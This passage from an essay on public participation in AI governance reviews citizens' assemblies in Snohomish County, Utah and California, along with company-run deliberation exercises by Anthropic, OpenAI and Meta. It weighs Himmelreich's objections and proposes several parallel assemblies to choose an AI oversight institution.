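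One of the 35 recommendations was for a "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, residents and county employees. A member told KNKX that the board should classify each AI system by its risk and plan how to audit it. This is the closest that any of the four exercises came to choosing an oversight institution, but the board would check the county's own software, not the companies that develop AI models. The recommendation shows that members wanted someone to continue their work. Nobody had asked them to compare the board with other overseers, so we can't conclude that they preferred it to, say, the county's elected auditor or a state regulator.

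The choice of question constrained what the members could conclude. One member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centers. She and a few others wrote their own list of environmental proposals, which the organisers eventually agreed to attach to the report as an appendix. The facilitators reasonably wanted to concentrate on things the county controls. The county executive also kept county staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so the members wrote rules for the staff without hearing from them.

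Utah Common Ground was less formal. A coalition of nonprofits held online and in-person meetings open to everyone, and The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making* describes one at a public library in May 2026. The facilitator told participants, "We are not deciding policy today." In an accompanying online poll, 93% of respondents wanted stronger precautions for young people who use AI, and 90% wanted protections for workers whose jobs AI threatens. People chose whether to take part, so these figures describe only the participants. Catherine Eslinger, an organiser, said that citizens' assemblies can be too expensive for many communities, and hoped that small cities and counties could copy this model.

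California's programme was the largest. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes a public questionnaire followed by live discussions with a smaller group that would reflect the state's workforce. The questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Anyone could answer it and ask to join the live discussions, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports over 2,700 participants, or about one Californian in 14,500. Matching the live group to the workforce makes sense for a question about jobs, but it would represent the public poorly on AI safety, since retired people and people who stay home to care for children bear those risks too.

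The results came out in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for the safe use of AI. A regulator, a court or a panel of auditors could carry out any of these.

California was meanwhile choosing its oversight institutions through a separate process. On 18 September, nearly four weeks before the results appeared, Newsom signed an order to speed up independent oversight of AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). In November a state agency proposed mandatory standards, independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. According to the Governor of California's *Governor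 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the proposal drew on advice from four experts and the state's emergency services office. One of the four was Gillian Hadfield, who had argued for licensed private regulators years earlier. The state is also setting up a framework under SB 813 for independent organisations that verify AI systems.

The proposals fit the Engaged California participants' wish for accountability, but many other proposals would too. The participants discussed jobs, while officials and experts decided who would test the models. This division of work was reasonable, but it means the state can't cite Engaged California as a public mandate for its auditors.

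### Exercises that companies ran

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online tool that finds points of agreement. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles used to train a model, and called the method Collective Constitutional AI. It found that about half of the public list overlapped with its own. A small model trained on the public version did as well as a comparison model at mathematics and language, and showed less social bias in tests.

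The experiment showed that a company can train a model on principles that members of the public wrote, but Anthropic kept control over its products. It later added a principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for its main Claude models, though it did not adopt the public constitution as a whole.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design ways of collecting "democratic inputs to AI". One team asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to difficult personal questions, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind its decisions. Afterwards it created a team to collect public views on how its models behave.

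In 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held their first large forum, where more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. The next, in 2023, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. After deliberating, most participants in each country thought it acceptable for chatbots to act like people and remember past conversations, provided that users knew. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, writes that it has since grown into a cross-industry effort. Cohere, Oracle and PayPal were among the companies that joined, and participants discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

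In all of these exercises, the company or its partners chose the questions, and the company could ignore the answers. Most of the questions were about how products should behave, which companies can reasonably decide with their customers' help. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta should be setting the rules. A company that follows public advice on how its chatbot talks may have a better and perhaps more popular product, but it gains no authority to decide which dangers are acceptable.

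Rose suggests that a "People's Constitutional AI Council" could move from public input to public oversight. For that to happen, a company or a legislature would have to give the council powers that the company couldn't take back. Meta's Oversight Board has such power over individual posts but not over Meta's rules.

### How much people change their minds

Lafont's worry about unrepresentative conclusions, and the assemblies themselves, would matter little if information and discussion barely changed people's views on AI. The best experiment on the subject suggests that information changes those views a good deal. Margalit and Raviv hired more than 1,500 workers, randomly assigned each a human or an AI "boss" to hand out tasks, and questioned them three times. Having an AI boss affected how well people worked but not whether they wanted governments to use AI in decisions about policing, welfare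 and similar matters. Reading information about the technology did change their views significantly, even when it conflicted with what they had believed or experienced.

The result supports assemblies, because it suggests that people learn from evidence rather than just repeating their general feelings about technology. It also means that whoever chooses the evidence has considerable power. The same people might reach different conclusions about AI auditors after hearing from a company whose models had failed an audit than after hearing from the auditor.

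Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discuss proposals in the Colorado AI Act, which regulated algorithms that make important decisions about people. It compared them with control groups of 273 and 67, respectively. With groups of this size, deliberation would have to move an evenly divided opinion by about 9 points nationally, or 18 points in Colorado, for a simple comparison with the control group to rule out chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after would detect smaller changes. Rose notes that Colorado later repealed and replaced the law, so public deliberation about a law doesn't prevent legislators from changing it.

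Discussion can produce much larger changes on other subjects. In Fishkin's "America in One Room", 523 American voters deliberated in 2019. Beforehand, nearly 80% of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to come legally, and afterwards about 40% did. Most people had already thought about immigration, but opinions on who should oversee AI are much less settled. Deliberation could therefore change them at least as much, and the result would depend even more on the briefing.

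The Snohomish members themselves describe a milder effect. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI, but came to see its value for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, began to give more weight to its social effects. These accounts are weak evidence that polarised opponents can be reconciled, because they come from a few people who had volunteered to meet the other side.

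### The argument against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that involving more people in more decisions about AI is the wrong goal, because many of those decisions don't need democratic approval. A company that uses AI to sort its warehouse, for example, exercises no public power over anyone. That is convincing about warehouses, but the Snohomish members were discussing a government tool that helps operators handle 911 calls and government cameras that read number plates. An AI regulator would also have power to fine companies and ban products, so the choice of regulator needs democratic authority.

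Himmelreich also considers extra participation redundant because democracies already have legislatures, agencies and courts. A supporter of assemblies could answer that Congress has passed few AI laws and that lobbyists have influenced other institutions. But an assembly without legal powers can only press legislators to fill gaps in the law.

His objection to the time participation takes is stronger. If only people with spare time take part, participation can make inequality worse. Snohomish reduced this problem with pay and childcare, but its assembly still took about 1,160 hours of members' time, roughly seven months of full-time work for one person, to advise one county on its own software. Nobody could repeat that for every AI system. That much time would be easier to justify for a single lasting decision, such as what kind of body should oversee the largest developers.

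According to Himmelreich, participation is also morally short-sighted, because people focus on problems they can see and miss less obvious ones. In Snohomish, people agreed most easily that nobody wanted to talk to a robot on the phone. Random selection helps by bringing in people with different problems, but it can't include future generations or the foreigners whom American models affect. Elected legislators also represent these groups badly, so this is a weakness of democracy in general.

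Finally, Himmelreich doubts that participation cures the injustices that motivate calls for it. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm needs a right to challenge the decision more than a seat in an assembly. He would rather make the agencies that govern AI more democratic, and Pettit's argument for letting people contest decisions supports a similar approach. Himmelreich is right that assemblies are a poor remedy for individual injustices and should not be added to every decision, but his objections are much weaker against asking citizens once who should be in charge.

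### Asking an assembly who should oversee AI

A California Assembly bill, *AB 2103* (2026), would make Engaged California permanent and give the legislature a part in choosing its topics. Legislators could then ask a randomly chosen citizens' assembly to compare a state commission, licensed auditors, a strengthened existing agency and company self-governance as ways to oversee AI, with the option of rejecting all four.

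Organizers should hold several assemblies at once, with different facilitators and speakers. Suppose three groups of Californians studied the same options separately. If all three chose licensed auditors, that would be good evidence that an informed public prefers them, regardless of who does the briefing. If one chose auditors, another a commission and the third a stronger existing agency, the legislature would know that the choice depended on the speakers or the mix of members, and that no institution could claim the public's considered support. A single assembly, like the one in Snohomish, can't distinguish these cases.

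Even agreement among the groups wouldn't establish premise 5 of the argument for a mandate, because the other 39 million Californians would have had no vote. California's legislature can put measures on the state ballot, so it could promise in advance to let voters decide on the assemblies' choice, and present it alongside the arguments that had persuaded the members. The institution would have a mandate if the measure passed, but the assemblies would have no authority to overrule voters who rejected it, as British Columbia's voters eventually rejected their assembly's plan.
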